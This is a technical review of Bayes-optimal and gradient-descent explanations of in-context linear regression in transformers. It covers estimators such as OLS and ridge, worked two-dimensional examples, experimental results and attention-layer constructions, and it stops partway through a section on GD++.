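# Bayes-optimal and algorithmic accounts of in-context regression in transformers

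## The regression task, the transformer and the candidate estimators

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to carry out a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI presented in 2020, made this ability famous. Given a few French words with their English translations, for example, it could translate the next word. It is hard to study how a network with fixed weights does this in language, because nobody can write down the best possible continuation of an ordinary prompt. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, studied the question in linear regression instead, where a formula gives the best answer. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models, from scratch and only on small regression problems. Turnbull and Simon (2026) still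 build on a version of this set-up in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*.

Researchers have proposed two explanations of how these models make predictions. On the Bayesian account, the trained transformer outputs the prediction a statistician would make by taking the distribution of training problems as a prior and updating it on the examples in the prompt. On the algorithmic account, the transformer's layers carry out the steps of a learning procedure, such as gradient descent, on those examples. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) still divides the theory into these two accounts. Both are claims about a few formulas that can be worked out by hand in two dimensions.

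### The task

A prompt holds k examples and a query. Each example is a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), in which the input xᵢ is a list of d numbers and the answer yᵢ is a single number. A hidden weight vector w, also d numbers long, links the two:

yᵢ = w·xᵢ + εᵢ

Here w·xᵢ is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up), and εᵢ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The query is one more input x, whose answer the network has to predict. The same w generates every answer in a prompt, and the literature calls this w the task. Each prompt has a newly drawn w, so the network has to infer w, or something that predicts as well, from the examples.

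To train such a network, researchers draw w and the inputs at random, usually from a standard Gaussian distribution, compute the answers, and adjust the network's weights to lower its squared error. In most versions the network predicts every yᵢ in the prompt from the pairs before it. A prompt of sixteen pairs therefore provides sixteen regression problems, with zero to fifteen preceding examples.

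"Weights" and "gradient descent" each refer to two things here. The network's weights, which may number in the millions, change during training and then stay fixed. The weight vector w has perhaps eight or twenty entries, belongs to one prompt, and never appears in the network's input. Ordinary gradient descent trains the network, while the algorithmic account concerns a second gradient descent that would take place within a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network from prompt to prediction.

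Settings differ from paper to paper. Garg and colleagues used d = 20, no noise and a new w for every prompt, about 32 million vectors over training. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, mostly used ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions, drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, and scored only the prediction for the final query. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used d = 8, up to sixteen pairs and σ² = 0.25. They also drew the training tasks from a fixed pool of M vectors, where M is the task diversity, and this change turned out to matter a good deal for the later debate. Inputs and noise are still new in every prompt, so the task vectors recur during training but whole prompts don't.

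### The transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. Garg and colleagues gave each xᵢ and each yᵢ its own token. They padded the scalar yᵢ with zeros to the length of xᵢ, then mapped both into a 256-dimensional space with a learned linear map. Von Oswald and colleagues put each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) into one token, and gave the query a token with a zero in place of the answer. The second layout makes it easier to set a network's weights by hand, because xᵢ and yᵢ start in the same vector.

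The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's running vector, called the residual stream. All later layers can use what a layer adds. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, describes layers writing features into small subspaces of the stream, which serve as channels that later layers read from. It credits the idea of such channels to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). The additive design suits the algorithmic account because the stream could hold a rough estimate that each layer improves a little.

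Information moves between tokens through attention. From each token, learned matrices compute three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. (This q is a piece of the machinery and has nothing to do with the query input x.) In softmax attention, the standard kind, a token h receives

h + P Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

where P is another learned matrix. The coefficients aᵢ are positive and add up to one, so the sum is a weighted average of the values, and tokens whose keys match q count for more. In practice, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains, the dot products are smaller by a factor of the square root of the key's length, which keeps the exponentials from running to extremes early in training. Linear attention leaves the exponentials and the normalisation out:

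h + P Σᵢ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ

In linear attention, the coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. Since q, k and v are all linear in the tokens, each output is a sum of products of the inputs, which makes linear attention much easier to analyse. It also differs substantially from the networks people use, so a result about linear attention needs further argument before it applies to softmax attention.

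In a full transformer, a layer usually runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, then applies a small feed-forward network to each token separately. This network supplies most of the non-linearity. Many models are causal, meaning that each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the model can make a prediction at every position without access to the answer. After the last layer, a linear readout turns the final vector into one number.

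### Four estimators

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, y the vector of answers, and X' the transpose of X. Most of what follows uses two summaries of the prompt, X'X and X'y. X'X is a d-by-d matrix that records how the inputs vary and overlap, and X'y is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its answer.

**Ordinary least squares (OLS)** picks the w that minimises the squared error on the prompt's examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many vectors fit equally well, and OLS then takes the shortest. The formula is

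ŵ = (X'X)⁺X'y

where the raised plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, a version of the matrix inverse that still exists when the ordinary one does not. OLS makes no assumption about where w came from.

**Ridge regression** has a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over w before seeing any examples. The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers for a given w. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product to sum to one gives the posterior, the distribution over w after seeing the examples. The posterior mean is the average of that distribution.

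The posterior mean matters because the networks are scored by squared error. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) recall the standard result that, for a given prompt, the expected squared error of any guess is the variance of the true answer plus the squared distance between the guess and the answer's mean. The guess does not affect the variance, so the best guess is the mean. Because the noise averages to zero, this mean is ŵ·x, where ŵ is the posterior mean of w. A predictor that outputs ŵ·x is Bayes-optimal for the prior used to compute ŵ, so the prior must be specified.

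Suppose the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ² in every direction, and the noise is Gaussian too. The logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

−½ ( |y − Xw|²/σ² + |w|²/τ² )

This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is again Gaussian and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives (X'X/σ² + I/τ²)w = X'y/σ², where I is the identity matrix, and multiplying through by σ² gives

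ŵ = (X'X + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹X'y

This is ridge regression, which can also be derived as least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. With τ² = 1, as in most of these experiments, the penalty coefficient is σ², so more noise means a larger penalty and an estimate closer to zero. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the same derivation for a Gaussian prior with any mean and covariance. As the noise goes to zero, ridge turns into OLS, so the two are the same predictor in noiseless experiments.

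**The memorising predictor** is Bayes-optimal under another prior, one that puts equal probability on the M training vectors w₁, …, w_M and none anywhere else. Its posterior mean is a weighted average of those vectors:

ŵ = Σₘ pₘwₘ, with pₘ proportional to exp( −Σᵢ (yᵢ − wₘ·xᵢ)² / 2σ² )

and the pₘ adding up to one. A training vector that fits the prompt badly loses its share exponentially fast. Before the first example every vector counts equally, and the estimate is their plain average. Raventós and colleagues call this predictor dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. It has the lowest possible expected error on the training distribution when M is finite, so a network that minimised its training objective perfectly would compute it. Ridge is, by contrast, the generalising predictor: its prior is the full Gaussian from which the researchers drew the M vectors in the first place.

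**One step of gradient descent** involves no prior. Take the loss ½|y − Xw|², whose gradient is X'(Xw − y). At w = 0 the gradient is −X'y, and a step of size η against it lands on

ŵ = ηX'y

Von Oswald and colleagues divide their loss by the number of examples, which only rescales η. Garg and colleagues' simple baselines include the average of the products yᵢxᵢ, which is one gradient step with η = 1/k.

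Further steps repeat the rule, replacing w with w − ηX'(Xw − y). If η is small enough, the sequence converges to OLS. When several solutions tie, it converges to the shortest, because a run that starts from zero only adds multiples of the inputs. The number of steps needed depends on the condition number of X'X, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the examples constrain w along one direction. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, since longer steps overshoot in its direction, and at that step size the estimate converges slowly along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard rate. The number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number for gradient descent, but only with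 its logarithm for iterative Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate of the inverse of X'X.

All four estimators depend on the prompt only through X'X and X'y. The formulas for OLS, ridge and the gradient step show this directly. For the memorising predictor, the squared error of a training vector wₘ expands to y'y − 2wₘ'X'y + wₘ'X'Xwₘ, and the first term cancels because it is the same for every training vector. Since all four estimators use the same two summaries, finding them inside a network would not settle which estimator it computes.

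### Two small prompts

Suppose d = 2, σ² = 0.25, and the prompt contains a single pair, x = (1, 1) with y = 1. Then X'y = (1, 1), and every entry of X'X is 1. OLS gives (0.5, 0.5), the shortest vector that fits the pair exactly. Ridge shrinks this to (0.444, 0.444). One gradient step gives η(1, 1), which matches the ridge estimate when η = 0.444. The memorising predictor depends on the vectors used in training. If these were only (1, 0) and (0, −1), the first fits the pair exactly, while the second predicts −1, is off by 2, and is less likely by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. Their weighted average is therefore (1, 0) to three decimal places.

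Now let the prompt hold two pairs: (1, 0) with y = 1, and (1, 1) with y = 0.

| Estimator | One pair | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, −1) |
| Ridge, σ² = 0.25 | (0.444, 0.444) | (0.690, −0.552) |
| Memorising predictor, M = 2 | (1.000, 0.000) | (0.881, −0.119) |
| One gradient step from zero | η(1, 1) | η(1, 0) |

The gradient step gives η(1, 0), which cannot equal the ridge estimate (0.690, −0.552) for any η. The second pair has the answer 0, so it adds nothing to X'y and has no effect on the gradient step. It does affect ridge, through X'X. The pair is evidence that the two entries of w sum to roughly 0, so ridge makes the second entry negative. At the query (0, 1), ridge predicts −0.552, while the gradient step predicts 0 for any step size.

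Ridge and the gradient step could tie on the first prompt because it had only one example. With a single pair, ridge reduces to yx/(|x|² + σ²), which always points the same way as the gradient step ηyx. Their lengths agree whenever η equals 1/(|x|² + σ²), which is 1/2.25 here. Single-pair prompts with inputs of that length therefore cannot distinguish the two estimators, however many are tested. An input of (2, 0) would distinguish them, because matching ridge would then require η = 0.235.

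A match on the second prompt does not identify ridge either. Two gradient steps, the first of size 1.399 and the second of size 0.394, also arrive at (0.690, −0.552). Those sizes suit the eigenvalues of this prompt's X'X, which are about 2.62 and 0.38 (a condition number of 6.9), and they would generally fail to match ridge on another prompt. Ruling out rival predictors therefore requires agreement over many varied prompts, and the strength of the evidence from a match depends on which rivals would have given different results on the chosen prompts.

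A transformer outputs a number but no weight vector ŵ, so Akyürek and colleagues compare it with the candidate estimators in two ways. The first measure is the average squared difference between the transformer's prediction and the estimator's on the same prompts. For the second, they hold the examples fixed, collect the transformer's predictions at many query inputs, fit a weight vector to those predictions, and measure its distance from the estimator's weight vector. They pay special attention to prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, where many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly and sensible learning rules still give different predictions for the query.

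Point predictions can also fail to identify the prior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use the same single pair, x = (1, 1) with y = 1, to compare a Gaussian prior with a spike-and-slab prior, which favours vectors with some entries at or near zero. Both posteriors have mean (0.5, 0.5), so they give the same point prediction at every query. At the query (1, −1), that prediction is 0. The predictive distribution under the Gaussian prior has a single peak at 0, while the one under the spike-and-slab prior has a peak on either side of 0 and little probability at 0 itself.

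## The case that transformers compute Bayes-optimal predictions

The Bayesian account starts from the training loss. If the training tasks come from a prior, the predictor with the lowest average error is the Bayesian one for that prior, so a network whose loss is close to the minimum must make nearly the same predictions. This argument applies to many kinds of network and task, and it is older than the experiments on linear regression.

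### From the training loss to the posterior

Given a prompt's examples D and a query x, the network outputs f(D, x) as its prediction of the answer y. Training lowers the average of (y − f(D, x))² over many prompts, each with its own w drawn from the prior.

Training cases that share the same D and x can come from different vectors w. The proportion from each vector depends on how common that vector is under the prior and how likely it was to produce the answers in D. By Bayes's rule, these proportions are the posterior. The network isn't given w, so it has to make one prediction for the whole group, and the best one is the group's mean answer for x. This is the posterior mean prediction, f*(D, x).

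Suppose, for example, that w is 1 or −1 with equal probability, that the noise has variance 1, and that the prompt holds one example, x = 1 with y = 0.5. This y is 0.5 away from the noiseless answer for w = 1 and 1.5 away from the one for w = −1, which makes w = 1 more likely by a factor of e. About 73% of the training cases with this prompt come from w = 1, and the rest from w = −1. Across all these cases, the answers at the query x = 1 average 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, so a network lowers its loss by moving its prediction towards 0.46. The network doesn't need a formula for the prior, because the sampling already produces the answers in the right proportions.

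Averaged over all prompts, the standard split of squared error into a variance and a squared distance reads

average loss of f = average variance of y given D and x + average of (f(D, x) − f*(D, x))²

Only the second term depends on the network, so the network's loss exceeds the minimum by exactly the average squared distance between its predictions and the Bayes-optimal ones.

Other networks output a whole probability distribution q for the answer, and researchers usually train these with log loss, −log q(y). Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, work out this case. Let p be the posterior predictive distribution, meaning the distribution of the query's answer once we average over the posterior. Within a group of cases that share D and x, the average log loss is

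−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) does not depend on the network, and the KL divergence KL(p‖q), which measures how far q is from p, is zero only when the two are equal. Minimizing log loss therefore requires matching the whole distribution, while minimizing squared error requires matching only its mean. The Gaussian and spike-and-slab priors that Aswadi and colleagues compared give the same point predictions on their prompt, but a network trained to the minimum of log loss would have to distinguish them.

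This argument applies to the exact minimum of the loss. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out the conditions for reaching it. Some setting of the network's weights must compute the Bayesian predictor, which requires enough capacity to hold the relevant facts about the prompt. There must be enough training cases for their average to approximate the average over the prior, and the optimiser must reach the minimum. Even then, the loss constrains the network only on prompts that training can generate, and only weakly on rare ones. An error on prompts with a total probability of one in a million adds only a millionth of its square to the loss. Ortega and colleagues point out that accuracy on inputs that never occur in training depends on how the network happens to generalise.

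The argument also does not show how the transformer computes its predictions. A network that inverted X'X, one that ran gradient descent to convergence, and an impossibly large lookup table would all have the same loss if they gave the same outputs.

### Recurrent networks and hidden concepts

Ortega and colleagues focused on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory state forward. In one example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely initially. After h heads and t tails, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), so a predictor needs to store only the two counts. They trained a small LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

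Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea systematically in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two sources of random reward. They picked tasks whose Bayes-optimal solution can be computed, and the trained networks behaved almost identically to that solution across 500 episodes of 20 steps and ten training runs per task.

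They also compared memory states by training a second network to translate the LSTM's states into the Bayesian predictor's and back. Translating into Bayesian states preserved the outputs. The reverse translation sometimes failed, probably because the LSTM keeps distinctions that the Bayesian predictor can drop. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but perhaps different LSTM states. This evidence is weaker than the behavioural match because untrained networks often matched states about as well. The likely reason is that a large random network already gives every history its own state.

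*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to language. The paper assumes that a hidden concept governs each training document. In a short biography, for example, the concept could be the conventions that set the order of name, nationality and occupation. A language model has to infer the concept to predict the next word well. A prompt that lists names with nationalities provides evidence about the concept, and the posterior concentrates on the right one as the number of examples grows.

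Such a prompt is odd, since real biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still become optimal as the number of examples goes to infinity, provided each example carries more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins can cancel. But they assume that the language model fits its training distribution exactly, which amounts to assuming the Bayesian behaviour. In their experiments on synthetic text, larger models also learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory does not explain. This can happen because the odd prompts are rare in training and so hardly affect the loss.

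### Linear regression with a Gaussian prior

In linear regression, a transformer's predictions can be compared exactly with the Bayesian predictor's. Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. They divided squared error by the dimension, 20, so that always predicting zero gives an expected error of 1. Their prompts had no noise, which makes OLS Bayes-optimal. With k examples, OLS recovers the weight vector w only along the k directions that the inputs span, so its expected error is 1 − k/20 until it reaches zero at 20 examples. The transformer's error stayed close to this line, at 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Because the Bayes-optimal error is zero at both lengths, these figures are also the squared distances from the Bayes-optimal prediction.

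Recalling similar tasks from training cannot explain this accuracy. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best-fitting of the 32 million training vectors would give an error of about 0.2.

They then altered the prompts without retraining the model. Most of these tests changed only the inputs or the scale of w. OLS remains the right answer in those cases because its formula does not depend on the input distribution or the scale of w.

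| Prompt | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | – | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Inputs confined to a 10-dimensional subspace | 0.036 | 0.0014 | 0.00057 |
| Each input coordinate keeps one sign across the examples, but not in the query | – | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| Query repeats one of the examples | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Weight vector tripled | – | – | 0.0278 |
| Inputs tripled | – | – | 0.58 |
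| Inputs divided by three | – | – | 0.30 |

When the query was orthogonal to all the example inputs, so that the examples carried no information about its answer, the model predicted roughly zero, as the posterior mean does. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the model matched OLS up to ten examples but then stopped improving, while OLS continued to improve. Multiplying or dividing the inputs by three reduced the model's accuracy most. The model had therefore generalized well beyond its training prompts, but it had not learned the OLS formula for all inputs.

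Another test added noise of variance 1 to the answers. Ridge regression would have been best, but the model had trained without noise and followed OLS, including its error peak when the number of noisy examples is close to the dimension. With up to 20 examples, this is consistent with a Bayesian predictor whose prior rules out noise. With more than 20, generally no weight vector fits all the noisy examples, so that prior yields no posterior. The loss argument therefore gives no prediction for those prompts, and the model's resemblance to OLS there reflects the procedure this network learned.

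Performance on long, noiseless prompts is also weak evidence about the prior. Once 20 examples determine w, every prior that allows w leads to the same prediction. The prior affects the best prediction only when examples are few or noisy, so the stronger tests use such prompts.

Akyürek and colleagues ran such a test on eight-dimensional tasks, with a main model of 16 layers and width 512. On noiseless data, the model's predictions and implied weight vectors both stayed within a squared distance of about 0.01 from those of ordinary least squares (OLS) for almost any number of examples. Nearest-neighbour averaging, one gradient step and ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 all matched the model less closely.

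Next they trained models under five combinations of noise variance σ² and prior variance τ². The Bayes-optimal predictor in each case is ridge regression with penalty σ²/τ². The table gives the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and each estimator's, in units of 10⁻⁵, on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions.

| Estimator | σ²/τ² = 0 | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
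| OLS | **1.25** | 13.4 | 39.6 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/16 | 11.0 | **3.29** | 11.2 | 82.4 | 292 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/9 | 34.9 | 9.65 | **3.86** | 45.0 | 215 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/4 | 169 | 86.4 | 43.9 | **3.30** | 68.1 |
| Ridge, penalty 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75.2 | **6.10** |

In every column, the estimator closest to the transformer is the one with the Bayes-optimal penalty. In the last three columns, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 and only the spread of the prior changed, from 1.5 to 1 to 0.75, yet the best-fitting penalty rose from 1/9 to 4/9. It would not have changed if the network applied one fixed regression rule or adjusted only to the noise. The test separates distant penalties better than neighbouring ones. At a ratio of 1/16, the ridge estimator with penalty 1/9 is only about three times as far from the transformer as the correct one.

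Smaller models did not match the Bayes-optimal predictions, as expected from the capacity condition. On noiseless prompts, where OLS is optimal, Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched OLS. Increasing width had a similar effect. The Bayesian account therefore describes what large, well-trained models converge towards, but explains little about what a one-layer model computes.

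### Priors for which ridge regression is wrong

With a Gaussian prior, a Bayesian transformer and one that does ridge regression make the same predictions. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2024) used a prior under which the predictions differ. Its tasks had ten dimensions and no noise. The first entry of the weight vector w was 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine were standard Gaussian.

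The Bayesian predictor for this prior computes a posterior mean for each of the two cases and averages them, weighting each by its posterior probability. Suppose the only example has first input entry 1, the squares of the other nine entries sum to 9, and y = 3. Given these inputs, y has mean 3 if the first weight is 3 and mean −3 if it is −3, with variance 9 in both cases. The odds in favour of 3 are e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the posterior mean of the first weight is 2.28. Doubling y to 6 raises this only to 2.89. OLS, ridge regression and any fixed schedule of gradient steps from zero give estimates that are linear in y for given inputs, so their estimates would double and they cannot match the Bayesian predictor here.

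Panwar and colleagues found that the transformer's errors followed those of the exact Bayesian predictor almost perfectly, and that its implied weights were nearly identical to the Bayesian ones at every prompt length. They conclude that a model trained on a mixture of tasks need not first identify the kind of task and then solve it, because the weighted average does both at once. The outputs support this as a sufficient description, but they don't rule out a selection step inside the network.

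Panwar and colleagues also changed the prior to test whether the model's preferences would follow. They used functions built from sine and cosine waves of up to ten frequencies. When every training function contained all ten, a model given two examples showed no preference for any frequency. When the training set mixed functions with different maximum frequencies, low frequencies were more common overall, and the model favoured them on short prompts. Training data skewed towards high frequencies reversed this preference, which would not have happened if the model had a built-in bias towards simple functions.

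For some other families the exact posterior is intractable, so Panwar and colleagues compared the transformer with an approximation by random sampling or, where the sampling failed to converge, with strong conventional methods. Such comparisons are less decisive. Garg and colleagues, for example, had earlier trained a model on weight vectors with only three non-zero entries out of 20. Its error was 0.58 at five examples and 0.09 at ten, compared with 0.62 and 0.08 for Lasso, a standard method for sparse problems, and an expected 0.75 and 0.5 for OLS. The transformer had clearly learned to use the sparsity, but Lasso is not the posterior mean for this prior, so the result can't show how close the model came to the optimum. Their decision-tree result has the same limitation. At 100 examples the transformer's error was 0.12, against 0.62 for the widely used XGBoost algorithm, or 0.31 when XGBoost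 received only the signs of the inputs, which are all that matter in these trees. Panwar and colleagues also report departures from the Bayesian predictor, chiefly when the training tasks came from a limited pool.

### Prior-data fitted networks and other tasks

Exact Bayesian inference is usually impossible to compute and the approximations are slow, so Müller and colleagues proposed training a transformer once on datasets sampled from a chosen prior, then using a single forward pass to get the posterior predictive distribution. The trained model, which they called a prior-data fitted network, divides the range of possible answers into intervals and assigns a probability to each.

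The first test used Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth functions whose posterior predictive distribution can be computed exactly. The network's means and confidence intervals were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones in the plotted cases. Its log loss came close to the exact predictor's for datasets of up to 2,000 examples, and the gap shrank when the network was trained on more datasets.

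They then made the smoothness and scale of the functions unknown too, so the posterior predictive distribution no longer had an exact solution. Predictions can still be compared by their log loss, because a lower average log loss means a smaller average KL divergence from the true distribution. By this measure the network came closer than two standard approximations, and it was more than 200 times faster than one of them and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

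With a prior over small neural networks, the same method beat all the baselines on a large benchmark of small real-world tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues later built TabPFN, a transformer for classifying small tables. Panwar and colleagues describe it as another model trained on samples from a prior to approximate the posterior predictive distribution. Success on real tables is evidence that the prior was well chosen, but it does not measure how accurately the network computes the posterior.

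*Universal priors* (2026) reports a more controlled match in empirical Bayes, where many unknown quantities share a prior that is itself unknown. The training data came from 2, 5 or 10 equally likely candidate priors, few enough to compute the exact Bayesian estimator. The experimenters chose candidates on which that estimator still made sizeable errors, so that two good estimators would not look alike simply because both were nearly perfect. The transformer's squared distance from the exact estimator was small compared with those errors.

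The evidence from classification is more mixed. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) gave a two-layer transformer labelled points from two Gaussian distributions and asked which distribution a new point came from. If the distributions are known, the best rule depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is the point's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under the other. In one task the distributions differed in variance, so the best rule depends on the point's squared length. In the other they differed in mean, and the best rule is a linear boundary whose position and direction change from prompt to prompt.

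| Task | Transformer | Oracle | Correlation with the true log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different variances | 83.0% | 84.0% | 0.60 (rank correlation 0.98) |
| Different means | 78.3% | 84.6% | 0.86 |

On the variance task, the model ordered the points almost perfectly and scored within one point of the oracle. On the means task, it fell 6.3 points short. Chaudhry and Gadkari infer from this gap that the model learned an approximate rule. But their oracle uses the true means and variances, which no predictor can know from a finite prompt. The proper Bayesian benchmark would average over the parameters that remain plausible given the examples. It would score below the oracle, probably by more on the means task, where it must infer a whole direction and a shift. Part of the gap is therefore unavoidable, and the experiment does not measure how much. However, the correlation fell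 from 0.86 to 0.57 when Chaudhry and Gadkari made the shifts much larger than in training, which does suggest an approximation.

### How much theory has proved

The loss argument describes a perfect minimiser and does not show how large a network must be, or how many training datasets it needs, to come close to one. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* gives such figures for semiparametric problems, in which the aim is to estimate one quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, while leaving most of the distribution behind the data unspecified. An estimator is efficient if, in large samples, its variance is as small as the problem allows.

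Let N be the number of observations in a dataset and K the complexity of the prior, roughly the number of coefficients needed to describe the distributions it covers. The proof first shows that the posterior mean is efficient if the prior is nearly flat over distances of about 1/√N and K grows slowly enough (K³ must at least become negligible next to N). It then shows that a trained transformer is also efficient. The transformer needs a number of parameters proportional to K² and at least on the order of K² training datasets, up to logarithmic factors. The result still holds if the distributions encountered in use differ somewhat from the training prior. The limit on this shift is similar to one in work by Ma and colleagues (2026) on nonparametric regression, where the unknown is an entire function.

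Two things limit what this theorem adds to the regression experiments. First, it assumes that training ends near the lowest achievable loss, and does not prove that gradient-based training gets that close. Second, efficiency is a large-sample property, and the prior's influence fades as N grows. An efficient transformer therefore need not match the posterior mean on prompts of five or ten examples, where Akyürek et al. and Panwar et al. found their most telling agreement.

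The guarantee also holds only on average, covering all but a vanishing share of the distributions that might generate the data. For a single fixed distribution, a guarantee that holds for every network with near-minimal loss requires a number of training datasets that is exponential in K. The decomposition of the loss suggests that this is because any one distribution and its close neighbours make up a tiny part of a complex prior, so a network can be badly wrong about them while its average loss stays close to the Bayesian minimum.

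## The case that the forward pass runs gradient descent

A one-layer transformer usually lacks the capacity for the Bayes-optimal prediction, and the loss argument is little help in working out what it computes instead. The algorithmic account specifies a computation for such models. Von Oswald and colleagues propose that, within one forward pass, a trained transformer builds a loss function from the examples in its prompt and lowers that loss by gradient steps. These steps train a second, much smaller linear model, whose weight vector exists only implicitly in the activations, the numbers the network computes for one prompt. Each layer takes one step, and the network's own weights encode the learning rule, including its step size.

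Von Oswald and colleagues call this mesa-optimisation, Hubinger and colleagues' (2019) term for an optimiser that arises inside a network as a by-product of training. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to next-token prediction, where the network would build a new linear model for each sequence and revise that model's parameters as more tokens arrive.

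### One attention layer as one gradient step

The basic construction needs a single layer of linear attention with one head. Each example is one token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query is the token (x, 0). Suppose the small model starts from w = 0. The matrices then do very little:

- The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the answer, so both turn (xᵢ, yᵢ) into (xᵢ, 0).
- The value matrix erases the input and flips the sign of the answer, giving (0, −yᵢ).
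- The projection matrix P multiplies everything by the step size η.

By the formula for linear attention, a token with input xⱼ then receives

η Σᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ)(0, −yᵢ) = (0, −(η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)·xⱼ) = (0, −ŵ·xⱼ)

The middle step only factors xⱼ out of the sum. The brackets then contain ηX'y, which is the estimate ŵ after one gradient step from zero. The query token changes from (x, 0) to (x, −ŵ·x) without any token storing ŵ itself, and the readout flips the sign to give the prediction ŵ·x.

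The layer also updates the example tokens, replacing each answer yⱼ with the residual yⱼ − ŵ·xⱼ, the part of the answer that the new estimate leaves unexplained. The gradient at any w is −X'(y − Xw), the same formula as at zero but with residuals in place of answers. A second layer of the same kind therefore takes the second gradient step, and each further layer takes another.

The two-pair prompt from the background shows this at work. Its pairs were (1, 0) with y = 1 and (1, 1) with y = 0, and two gradient steps of sizes 1.399 and 0.394 led to the ridge estimate (0.690, −0.552). Give two layers these step sizes and the query (0, 1). The answer entries of the three tokens are then:

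| Token's input | At the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −0.399 | 0.310 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −1.399 | −0.138 |
| Query (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.552 |

The query's dot products with the two inputs are 0 and 1, so only the second pair can directly change the query's entry. That pair's answer starts at 0, so it contributes nothing in the first layer. By the second layer its entry is −1.399, and the query's entry rises by 0.394 × 1.399 = 0.552. Flipping the sign gives the ridge prediction, −0.552. The second layer uses the updated residuals, which carry the information in X'X that a single gradient step ignores.

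Von Oswald and colleagues compute keys and values from the examples only, because the query token has a non-zero answer entry in later layers and would otherwise count as an example. Their construction isn't unique. The output depends on the weights only through two matrix products, projection times value and key times query, so doubling one product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. The step sizes are part of the network's weights, so training sets them once for all prompts, and they could not be set to 1.399 and 0.394 just for the prompt above.

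The construction also depends on the token layout. Hagiwara (2025), in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, points out that linear attention always multiplies three copies of the prompt matrix, so multiplying just two matrices requires the prompt to include something like an identity matrix. Hagiwara removes this restriction by adding a constant bias matrix to each copy, then builds gradient descent for ridge regression with a more natural layout. For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) gives almost the same matrices as von Oswald and colleagues, but replaces yᵢ in the regression token with a list of class labels.

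### Correcting the inputs with GD++

When the condition number of X'X is large, plain gradient descent needs many steps, and each one costs a layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a small change to the matrices speeds it up. The value matrix now keeps the input as well as the negated answer, and P multiplies the input part by −γ, a second learned number. Besides taking its gradient step, the layer then changes every input, including the query's:

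xⱼ ← xⱼ − γX'Xxⱼ = (I − γX'X)xⱼ

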